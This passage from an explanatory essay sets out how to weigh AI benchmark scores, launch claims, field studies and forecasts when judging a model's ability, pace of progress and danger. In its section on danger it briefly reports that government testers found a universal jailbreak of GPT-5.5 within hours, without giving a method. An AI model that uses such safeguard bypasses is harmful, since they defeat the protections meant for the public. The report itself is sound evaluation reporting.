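Most of these problems make a score look better than it should. But a score can also understate what users can achieve, because a benchmark usually reports one model's success on one attempt, and users can try several models several times. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the size of this gap. They ran 21 models ten times each on the questions of 16 benchmarks, and calculated how well someone could do by sending each question to the model most likely to get it right.

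The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average, and this ideal selection scored 88.8%. Fowler and colleagues describe the improvement as a 54% reduction in errors. That figure is an average of 16 separate reductions, and some of the largest come from tests that were almost saturated. On one set of Python problems, for example, going from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as an 80% reduction. Between the two overall averages, errors fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%.

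Picking whichever model happened to do best on each question would reward luck, so Fowler and colleagues estimated that effect and removed it. Switching between models still produced a gain, which shows that the models have different strengths.

The paper's headline figure is an 82% reduction in errors. Fowler and colleagues got it by letting every model attempt every question ten times and assuming that a perfect judge, at no cost, picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. Under that assumption, the average score rises to 95.2%.

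The result depends heavily on assuming a perfect judge. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, a perfect judge scores 100% from one attempt per model. But if 21 models guessed at random, at least one would choose the right option 99.8% of the time, and a perfect judge would pick that answer. The 100% is therefore almost no evidence of the models' knowledge of science.

The extra attempts also raise the average cost per question from about $0.17 to $9.34 by the paper's own figures, although the abstract describes the 82% as a comparison at matched cost. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score rises from 40.8% to 74.2%, while the cost per task rises from $2.61 to $122.89. Fowler and colleagues think a procedure that stops at the first good answer would be much cheaper.

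Real judges make mistakes, but they can still help a lot. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the judge approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Someone who keeps asking until the judge approves will end up with a right answer about 86% of the time. If the model is right only 5% of the time, this falls to about 32%, because most of the answers the judge approves are wrong. Repeated attempts are therefore a poor way to get results on the hardest questions unless the checking is nearly perfect, as it is for a computer-checked proof. How far a published score understates what people can do with a model depends on how well they can check its work.

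### From a saturated puzzle test to general intelligence

One bold inference from a benchmark in 2026 was that GPT-6 Astra amounted to artificial general intelligence. At the launch, Brockman said of the moment when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model," according to Live Science. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* adds that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was even vaguer a few days later, when, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he said that the AGI era was beginning and that people could date it from Astra, the model before it or the one after.

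A claim that fits three different models is hard to test. Earlier in the year, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quoted Brockman as saying that he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would still be "jagged" when it came, or very good at some things and oddly bad at others. The same article reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thought AGI had already been achieved, if it meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. People may agree about what the models can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

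OpenAI's Charter, as Business Standard points out, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company's launch materials didn't formally claim that Astra met this definition. ARC-AGI-3 is little help in judging whether it does, because playing the benchmark's games isn't economically valuable work. Astra's scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a business process with many steps, are more relevant. Without human scores on the same tasks, these results don't prove that Astra is worse than people at such work, but neither they nor its fall in the rankings for workplace tasks comes close to showing that it is better at most of it.

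The puzzles matter more under ARC Prize's definition, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize therefore counts moves. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who had finished the level, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits it had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could solve the games. Given these results, anyone who held that view in the spring should have dropped it in September.

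But "any skill" covers far more than these games. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize praised the result but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It had already said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not be proof of AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the score.

A test like this is more informative when a model fails it than when it passes. Ordinary people can work out these games, so a model that fails is missing something that people have. Passing shows that the model has closed that gap, but it may have others. ARC Prize designs its benchmarks to find such gaps one after another and is already considering how to test open-ended invention next.

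Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was more favourable than his reputation might suggest, calling the model "pretty impressive" and probably a genuine advance. He was especially pleased by ARC Prize's finding that Astra writes itself compact notes on the objects and rules of each game, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world. He had an interest in reading the result that way, but anyone can see the notes. He wrote that "THE key question" was how robust this ability is. He expected the model to perform best where a program can check the answers, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

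The ARC-AGI-3 result partly answers his question. Astra hadn't seen the official games before, so it can't have relied on memorised solutions, and it succeeded on nearly all of them. The result doesn't show how Astra would do when the rules change halfway through, when chance plays a part, or when nobody has decided what counts as winning. Testers could build games like that, and if a model kept most of its score on them, that would be much better evidence of general ability than another point on the existing set.

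Marcus would also like to see models attempt the ten tasks in a bet he made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, at the end of 2024. The list, reprinted in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, includes learning almost any new video game within hours, following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Three days after the launch, Marcus credited Astra with perhaps one or two of the ten. The tasks are more varied than a set of puzzles, but some are too hard for this purpose. Hardly any human could win a Nobel prize, and a system could outperform people at most paid work, which is all OpenAI's definition requires, without ever winning one.

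## Weighing evidence that arrives after release day

Outsiders start testing a model as soon as they get access to it, but some of the best evidence appears long after most people have stopped arguing about it.

| Evidence | Usually arrives | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rerun | Launch day to a few months later | Whether someone else gets the same score | It inherits the benchmark's faults |
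| User reports | Hours to weeks | Which problems the benchmarks missed | The people who post are an odd sample |
| Trial on one's own tasks | Days to weeks | Whether to switch models for a particular job | It covers few tasks and one workplace |
| Field study | Months to years | Whether output rises in real workplaces | Many other things change at the same time |
| Controlled experiment | Months to years | Whether AI caused a difference | The models are often out of date |

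Rerunning a benchmark is a good way to catch a score that depends on special conditions, as Epoch AI did with o3. A matching result shows that the developer's figure is reproducible, but not that the model is useful. The rerun also repeats any broken tasks in the original test.

### Who paid, who granted access, and who could have kept it quiet

Funding is often the easiest of these to check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences funded the work, and OpenAI supplied credits for running its own model. The findings about that model were unflattering, so the credits don't seem to have influenced them much. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots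 help beginners in a laboratory. One of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. All three companies whose models were tested are among its founders.

Later tests are more independent than launch-day ones in at least one respect, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale, while the developer chooses who tests it before then. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Mythos Preview. But buying access isn't always enough. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

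It's harder to find out whether someone could have withheld the results. If testers can drop unwelcome findings, the published ones will mislead even when each is accurate. Hong and colleagues registered their plan publicly before participants began, so people could have noticed if no results appeared. But an advisory board had to authorise publication, and two funders each had a seat on it. This matters because AI companies might welcome the main result, which was no significant benefit to novices. The paper also reports several signs of a benefit, which is somewhat reassuring.

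Testers can have a non-financial stake in the results. Some of the core team behind the research-agent study have a reputation for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They disclosed this and published the expert reviews so that others could disagree.

### What early users notice

Early reports come mostly from enthusiasts, heavy users and people the developer invited, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to post. Their choice of tasks can also skew the comparison. Suppose an old model and a new one each succeed on 60% of someone's tasks, independently of each other. If that person tries the new model only on the old one's failures, it will solve 60% of them and look far better, though the two are equally good. This test leaves out the tasks that only the old model could do. Users who have spent months adapting their instructions to the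 old model may instead find the new one worse for a while.

Some reviewers deal with this by collecting many reactions and comparing them with what people usually say. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, argues that judging reactions takes "volume and calibration". After every launch, some people complain that the model is bad or that the service has got worse, and others call it great whatever its quality. He saw people call Opus 4.8 terrible, which he thought was obviously untrue. He therefore looks for patterns across dozens of data points, including the developer's own tests in the system card.

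A reader could roughly compare the complaints about a new model with those after earlier launches. If about 30% of the replies to a reviewer's usual question have been negative after each recent launch, then 60 negative replies out of 200 would be normal, but 100 would suggest that something is wrong with the model or the product around it. The comparison works only if the reviewer asks the same audience in the same way each time.

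Blind comparisons remove the effect of a model's name. On the website Arena, a user submits a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes before learning which models wrote them. Users can also mark both answers as bad. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Arena staff member Gostev (2026) reports that users did this in 17–20% of votes on pairs of top-25 models before reasoning models arrived, and in about 9% in the latest period. For requests from software experts, the share fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Results improved less in medicine, finance and law.

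The 9% is the rate at which both models fail. If two equally good models failed independently, each would have to fail 30% of the time for both to fail 9% of the time. In practice, both models tend to fail on the same hard requests, so the rate for one model is probably between 9% and 30%. Users may also bring harder requests than they used to, which would hide some of the improvement. Arena also runs private evaluations, which outsiders can't compare with the results it publishes.

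User reports are probably most valuable when someone turns a complaint into a test. Gostev put together about 155 questions that make no sense, such as how much of the variation in a team's release schedule comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names. The GPT and Gemini models he tested treated the questions as sensible about half the time, and letting a model reason more sometimes made it do so more often.

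### How practitioners used benchmarks in 2024

Professionals were already cautious about benchmarks in 2024. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States that September, including academics, engineers, policy researchers and a nurse. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but more often to rule a model out than to approve one. They rarely decided whether to launch based on a good score, though a bad one could end a project. One software developer said they had never seen anyone make a critical decision because of a benchmark.

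Rankings mattered to academics, one of whom said that a paper whose method didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. People building products or advising on policy needed to know whether a model was good enough, and they couldn't learn that from a ranking. Many wrote their own tests, sometimes with help from experts in the field, and others read the model's answers by hand. A researcher working on medical AI had found that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't carry over to the clinic. Benchmarks were more useful in speech recognition, because the usual score counts wrongly transcribed words, which is close to what users care about.

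The interviews covered only nineteen people, some of whom recommended one another, so they can't show how common these habits were. They also took place just as reasoning models were arriving, and today's benchmarks include many longer and more realistic tasks. But it still seems sensible to use a public score to make a shortlist and something else to make the choice.

### More code, and somewhat more software

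Programming has some of the best field evidence, because software teams record almost everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

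That doesn't mean AI doubled their output, since much else at the company could have changed. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with further use. Two other methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't started yet, gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows over time, but they are more confident that there was a gain than about its size.

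The study period covered the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which reviewers had called large advances in coding. The researchers looked for a jump after each release and couldn't separate it from the general rise in AI use. As a check, they pretended that a model had come out in August 2025 and found as large an effect as for the real releases. The check is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out that month. Even so, the company's records don't show which model each developer used, so the study can't measure how much any one launch mattered.

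People also reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, so quality didn't obviously collapse, but that measure might miss slower damage. The company was keen on AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound, not an industry average. No employee of the company was an author, but a company whose AI programme had failed might have been less willing to share its records.

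It takes more work to get from a pull request to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their later output. Tools that complete the code a programmer is typing raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%.

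Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves. Comparing 140% with 30% is fairer, and the gap is still large.

Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If we give the two equal weight, to keep the example simple, a stage produces

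$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is what arrives from the previous stage, $H$ is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling $X$ raises the stage's output by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by no more than 26%, because people still have to review it and decide what to ship.

The effect on consumers was smaller still. New apps arrived faster in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

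### Research agents and laboratory novices

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI on research that a program can't score, so they took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't made public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power, to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors scored the agent's papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

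The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments, though most of the collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their judgment was much worse than their engineering. One agent, assigned to design a system that warns when a particular kind of model becomes less accurate, dropped six approaches within fourteen hours and settled on a paper about why they didn't work. Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism and received many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

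A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had many of the same problems. But there were only two questions, and the reviewers, who had their own answers in mind, knew that an AI had written the papers. The exact scores therefore deserve less weight than the logs of what the agents did.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised controlled trial, the strongest design of the four. In the summer of 2025, they split 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

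Those percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and tended to get further through the procedures. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

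Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and 12% of the other group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models did well on written biology tests, so the trial is decent evidence that such scores can overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

### Why the strongest studies describe old models

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. When Kirgis and colleagues published their results on Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 was already out. Journals can be slower still. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* announced a *Science* article with a 2026 print date and data up to the end of 2024. The article's 2025 preprint, *Who is using AI to code?* by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, estimated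 that AI had raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6%. That doesn't contradict the much larger effects in Demirer and colleagues' study, because coding agents became common only later.

Some of the delay is unavoidable because researchers have to recruit people, wait for results and analyse them. The effect can also take longer to develop than a model stays current. At the company studied by He and colleagues, developers needed about nine months with AI tools to double their output, and Anthropic released three major models in the last eight months of the study.

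A finding that AI could do something is usually more likely to hold for newer models than a finding that it couldn't. GPT-6.2 Astra can presumably do the engineering that Opus 4.8 did, but it may or may not still abandon good ideas too early. For the same reason, a trial in which models from mid-2025 failed to help novices is little reassurance about the models of December 2026.

Findings about workplaces probably stay accurate longer than findings about models. A new release doesn't make human reviewers read faster, although companies may decide to rely on them less. Older studies can also help explain results that seem to conflict. He and colleagues cite a trial with early-2025 tools in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI. They suggest that short trials miss the gains that come with practice, and that AI helps less with old code. At their company, adopting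 AI raised output by 44% in newer projects and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

### A trial on forty tasks

Someone who has to choose a model this month can't wait for a field study, but can use the same methods. Suppose a housing charity uses an AI model to draft replies to tenants' questions and is deciding whether to switch to a new one.

1. Before anyone tries the new model, a manager draws 40 questions at random from the last three months. Choosing only the old model's failures would bring back the bias of early user reports.
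2. A colleague runs both models on every question, with the same instructions and documents, one attempt each, at the effort level the charity would pay for.
3. That colleague removes the models' names and any telltale formatting, shuffles the answers and keeps the key.
4. Two advisers grade each answer separately as usable or not, where "usable" means that they could send it after five minutes of editing. A third settles disagreements.
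5. Before anyone sees an answer, the charity writes down its pass mark. It will switch if the new model has at least seven more usable answers than the old one and no more answers containing a dangerous mistake.

Hong and colleagues took similar precautions. Two couriers collected the samples, staff assessed samples from both groups together, and the analysts wrote their code before learning who had used AI. They lowered one threshold for success after the trial ended, but before they knew which group the change would help. The charity could fix an unreasonable pass mark in the same way, as long as nobody has opened the key.

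Suppose these are the results:

| | New model usable | New model not usable |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model usable** | 22 | 2 |
| **Old model not usable** | 9 | 7 |

The old model has 24 usable answers and the new one has 31, so the new one just passes, provided its dangerous mistakes don't outnumber the old model's. The models differed on 11 questions, and the new one won nine of them. If they were equally good, it would win at least nine of 11 only about 3% of the time. Eight wins to three would be much less convincing, because the new model would do at least that well by luck about 11% of the time.

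The new model's advantage is 17.5 percentage points, but the 95% range runs from about 2 to 33. That is enough to decide to switch, but far too imprecise to predict how much time the charity will save. The advisers should also record how long they spend checking and editing each answer, because a model that writes more for people to check may save them no time.

It's worth asking the advisers to guess which model wrote each answer. If they are right much more than half the time, they may have recognised a model's style, and their opinion of the company could have affected the grades.

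A trial this small will often miss a useful improvement. If the new model's true advantage were 12.5 points and the two models differed about as often as they did here, the new model would reach the pass mark only about one time in three. So if it fails, the charity hasn't found a good enough reason to switch yet, and could try again with 40 fresh questions. It shouldn't keep adding questions until the new model passes, because even a model that is no better might eventually pass with enough chances.

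## Deciding how far to change a belief

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the claim that a new model can finish most day-long software tasks without help. Then the developer announces a very high score on a coding benchmark. How much the person should raise their estimate depends on how likely such a score would be if the claim were false, a question people often forget to ask.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

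Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief, is easiest to use with odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The old odds come from the prior, the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. A prior of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

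The numbers in this example are illustrative. A model that can do day-long tasks would very probably score high on the benchmark, say 90% of the time. Many models that can't do them, say 60%, would also score high, because benchmark tasks tend to be shorter and tidier and developers train on similar ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of 27%.

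The same person then runs a private trial on day-long jobs from their own company, with blind grading like the housing charity's. A model passes 80% of the time if it can do such jobs and only 10% of the time if it can't. The second figure is low because the developer couldn't train on these jobs and they are as long as the claim requires. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds from 0.375 to 3 and the probability to 75%.

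The table gives the effect of each result by itself, starting from 20%.

| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Low benchmark score | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Passed private trial | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| Failed private trial | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 5% |

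A low score on the benchmark is much more informative than a high one. A high score was 66% likely before anyone ran the test, so seeing one shouldn't change a belief much. Practitioners interviewed in 2024 likewise said they used benchmarks more often to rule a model out than to approve one.

The 60% is the hardest number to choose. One way to estimate it is to count how many earlier models with similarly impressive scores turned out to be unable to do the work. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, because if the true figure is between 40% and 80%, the high score raises the probability to between 22% and 36%, which shouldn't convince anyone.

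People with different priors will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. After the high score and the passed trial, someone who started at 2% should be at about 20%, and someone who started at 60% should be at about 95%. To judge whether a person reacted sensibly to a launch, we need to know what they thought before it as well as after.

### Counting the same evidence five times

Launch tables usually include more than one coding benchmark, but multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if each result is independent evidence. If a model scores high on five benchmarks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, treating them as independent means multiplying the odds by 1.5 five times, which raises the probability from 20% to about 65%.

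The multiplication is correct only if the five results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Suppose that all five benchmarks consist of short tasks with automatic tests, and that the developer trained the model heavily on such tasks. After the first high score, the other four are nearly certain whether or not the model can work for a day without help. If each is 98% likely when the claim is true and 97% likely when it is false, the four together raise the probability only from 27% to 28%.

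The mistake also affects every later estimate. Someone who treated the five scores as independent would reach 94% after the private trial, when they should be at about 76%.

Real benchmarks fall somewhere between these extremes. The average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data doesn't show where. Abler models do better at everything, so benchmark scores would rise together even if they were excellent evidence. The answer depends on whether scores also rise together among models that can't do the work. A reader can check for this by looking for a single explanation, other than the claim itself, that would produce all five scores. If there is one, such as heavy training on short tasks, the five scores should count as little more than one. Commentary has the same problem, since ten enthusiastic articles based on the same launch table provide no more evidence than the table does.

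### What should change a belief about ability

Evidence about an AI's ability is strongest when the tested tasks closely resemble those in the claim, so the claim has to say which tasks it covers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested an AI on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimates that the AI did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. He had given it one or two hours' worth of written guidance and occasionally told it to keep going.

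Both projects were easy to check. The AI could write tests, run them and keep fixing what failed, so a bad decision early on didn't ruin the result. Greenblatt thinks the time horizon on tasks that are this easy to check and need no new ideas is about 20 times longer than on METR's set. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he thinks it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The same model could therefore have a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of software work than on another, which makes "day-long software tasks" too vague a phrase to bet on.

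For research work at OpenAI, the company's own figures count against the example claim. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded by themselves at 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

It would be reasonable to raise an estimate of a model's ability sharply after it passed several private trials of the relevant work in different organisations, or to lower it sharply if the model kept failing such trials when competent people had set it up properly and given it enough time. A single failure on launch day may only reflect a faulty connection, and a high score on another public benchmark adds little evidence.

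### What should change a belief about pace

A single release rarely shows that the pace of AI progress has changed. Several releases in a row that beat the trend would be better evidence that progress has sped up, as would a direct measurement of how much AI is speeding up research.

Mythos Preview shows why it helps to wait for the next model. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the model made roughly six months of progress in three months on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Over the next two months, progress returned to its earlier rate. Wiblin therefore thought Anthropic had most likely trained an unusually large model earlier than expected, which would produce a jump without changing the pace. But he was working from two data points, and he said that another speed-up in Anthropic's next release would be a big deal.

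Later evidence from inside the company suggested otherwise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a single jump still fits the public models alone, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Someone who relied on launch tables could have missed the rough doubling in pace that METR reported in November.

Anthropic wrote down in advance what would count as a dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that overall progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and that the cause has to plausibly be AI itself rather than, for example, more computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet"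 it. Because the company set the condition beforehand, outsiders can argue about whether it has been met, and it is harder for anyone to redefine "dramatic" after seeing the data.

Some striking figures about the pace of AI development are weak evidence because they are about equally likely under very different explanations. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out two situations that would both produce the eightfold rise. In one, AI makes coding at least 23 times faster, but extra code is worth little without other kinds of work, so researchers are only 2.75 times as productive overall. In the other, AI speeds up coding far less, but extra code is so valuable that researchers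 spend nearly all their time producing it. Because we would see the eightfold rise in either situation, the likelihood ratio between them is about 1, and we can't use the rise to work out which one Anthropic is in.

In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt writes that "four times" could mean several things. He would take the result very seriously if it meant that AI helped Anthropic as much as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. He would then cut his median estimate of the time until an automated coder from four years to about 1.3. But his own guess for this kind of speed-up was 1.55 times, and the public had almost no details of the poll,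 so he didn't make that revision.

He also estimated what a real fourfold speed-up would do to AI progress. Research needs computing power as well as people, so he assumes that its pace grows with labour speed to the power of 0.55. He also assumes that research accounts for two thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 4^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75$$

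The exponent is a guess. At 0.3 and 0.7, which he considers somewhat plausible, the answer would be about 1.3 and 2.1.

Sharply lowering an estimate of the pace of AI progress would require the opposite kind of evidence, such as several flagship models from different companies falling well below the trend, with no better models unreleased. Greenblatt thinks some people at Anthropic would also expect slower progress if a careful measurement found that AI was helping them much less than they believed. Wiblin sees a lack of evidence about messy work. In the first half of 2026, AI managers were running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and both were losing money. If such businesses started to compete with ones run by people, he would take it as a sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs.

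### What should change a belief about danger

Evidence about a model's danger has to cover its safeguards and who can access it, as well as its skill. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview at hacking, but OpenAI released it to the public in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version.

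That assurance should reduce a reader's concern a little. OpenAI would probably have said something similar if the repair was only partial, so the likelihood ratio isn't far from 1. If the institute had tried and failed to break the final version, a much larger reduction would have been justified. A large increase would have been reasonable if the institute had broken it again within hours, or if criminals had used the model in a serious attack that they couldn't have carried out without it. The release of an equally capable model for anyone to download would also have justified a large increase, because users can remove the safeguards from such a model.

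A reader can avoid some motivated reasoning by deciding how far to revise a belief before seeing the results. While the trial with laboratory novices was still under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates moved into a notably narrower range after they learned the results. They also saw one another's forecasts, so the trial results may not fully explain the narrowing.

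### Eighteen forecasters and some imaginary results

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used a similar method in August 2025 for METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, and then how their answers would change if AI achieved various results.

The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", which counts both larger training runs and better methods. If a developer doubles its computing power and its methods now need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

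The experts' median probability for this was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Three hypothetical results had quite different effects:

- **Beating human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month.** The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap between the groups nearly closed.
- **Beating human experts on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench.** Neither group found this very informative, since many of them already expected it by 2027.
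- **A panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers.** The experts now thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

METR describes the two groups' forecasts for the month-long projects as converging, but almost all of the change was in the superforecasters' forecasts. If we simplify by treating each group's median as one person's belief, the implied likelihood ratio was about 2.5 for the superforecasters and barely above 1 for the experts. Perhaps the experts already expected AI to complete such projects, or thought that a shortage of chips would limit progress anyway.

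The RE-Bench example is the more useful one for people who read launch posts. One participant thought the hypothetical score was "very likely to happen", and another expected developers to end up training for the test even if they didn't intend to. Both are reasons to expect the score whether or not AI research is about to accelerate, so a headline about it should change a reader's belief about that acceleration very little.

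Experts and superforecasters stayed far apart on what would happen to the world. The pilot covered four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions but didn't close the gap. The odds form of Bayes' rule explains how this can happen, since a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise an estimate of 18% to 40% but an estimate of 0.5% to only 1.5%.

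The experts and superforecasters also disagreed partly because they interpreted the question differently. The experts mostly assumed that a threefold acceleration would involve artificial general intelligence. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. More benchmark results wouldn't resolve this kind of disagreement.

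The pilot had only 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different with other people. METR also says that its experts weren't representative of the field. Still, the pilot found that a month-long project would change some minds and that another good score on short tasks wouldn't. Human judges clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in the summer of 2026, which suggests that AI hadn't reached that standard by then.

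### Greenblatt changes his mind twice

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 at about 25%. In August, after GPT-5, he lowered it to about 15%. He also lowered his estimate for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The first revision nearly halved the odds, which means he treated the evidence as nearly twice as likely if full automation would not come by 2029 as if it would.

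Although the title of his post names GPT-5, he told a reader that most of his revision came from progress over 2025 as a whole. He had thought AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210 days but slower than the burst he had considered plausible.

For automation by 2029, he wanted to see AI do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. To get there, the length of tasks AI can do would have to double every 96 days. He gave that a 25% chance and expected it to double about every 170 days. After that, AI would still have to automate research engineering, which he thought would probably take substantially more than a year, and then the rest of AI research.

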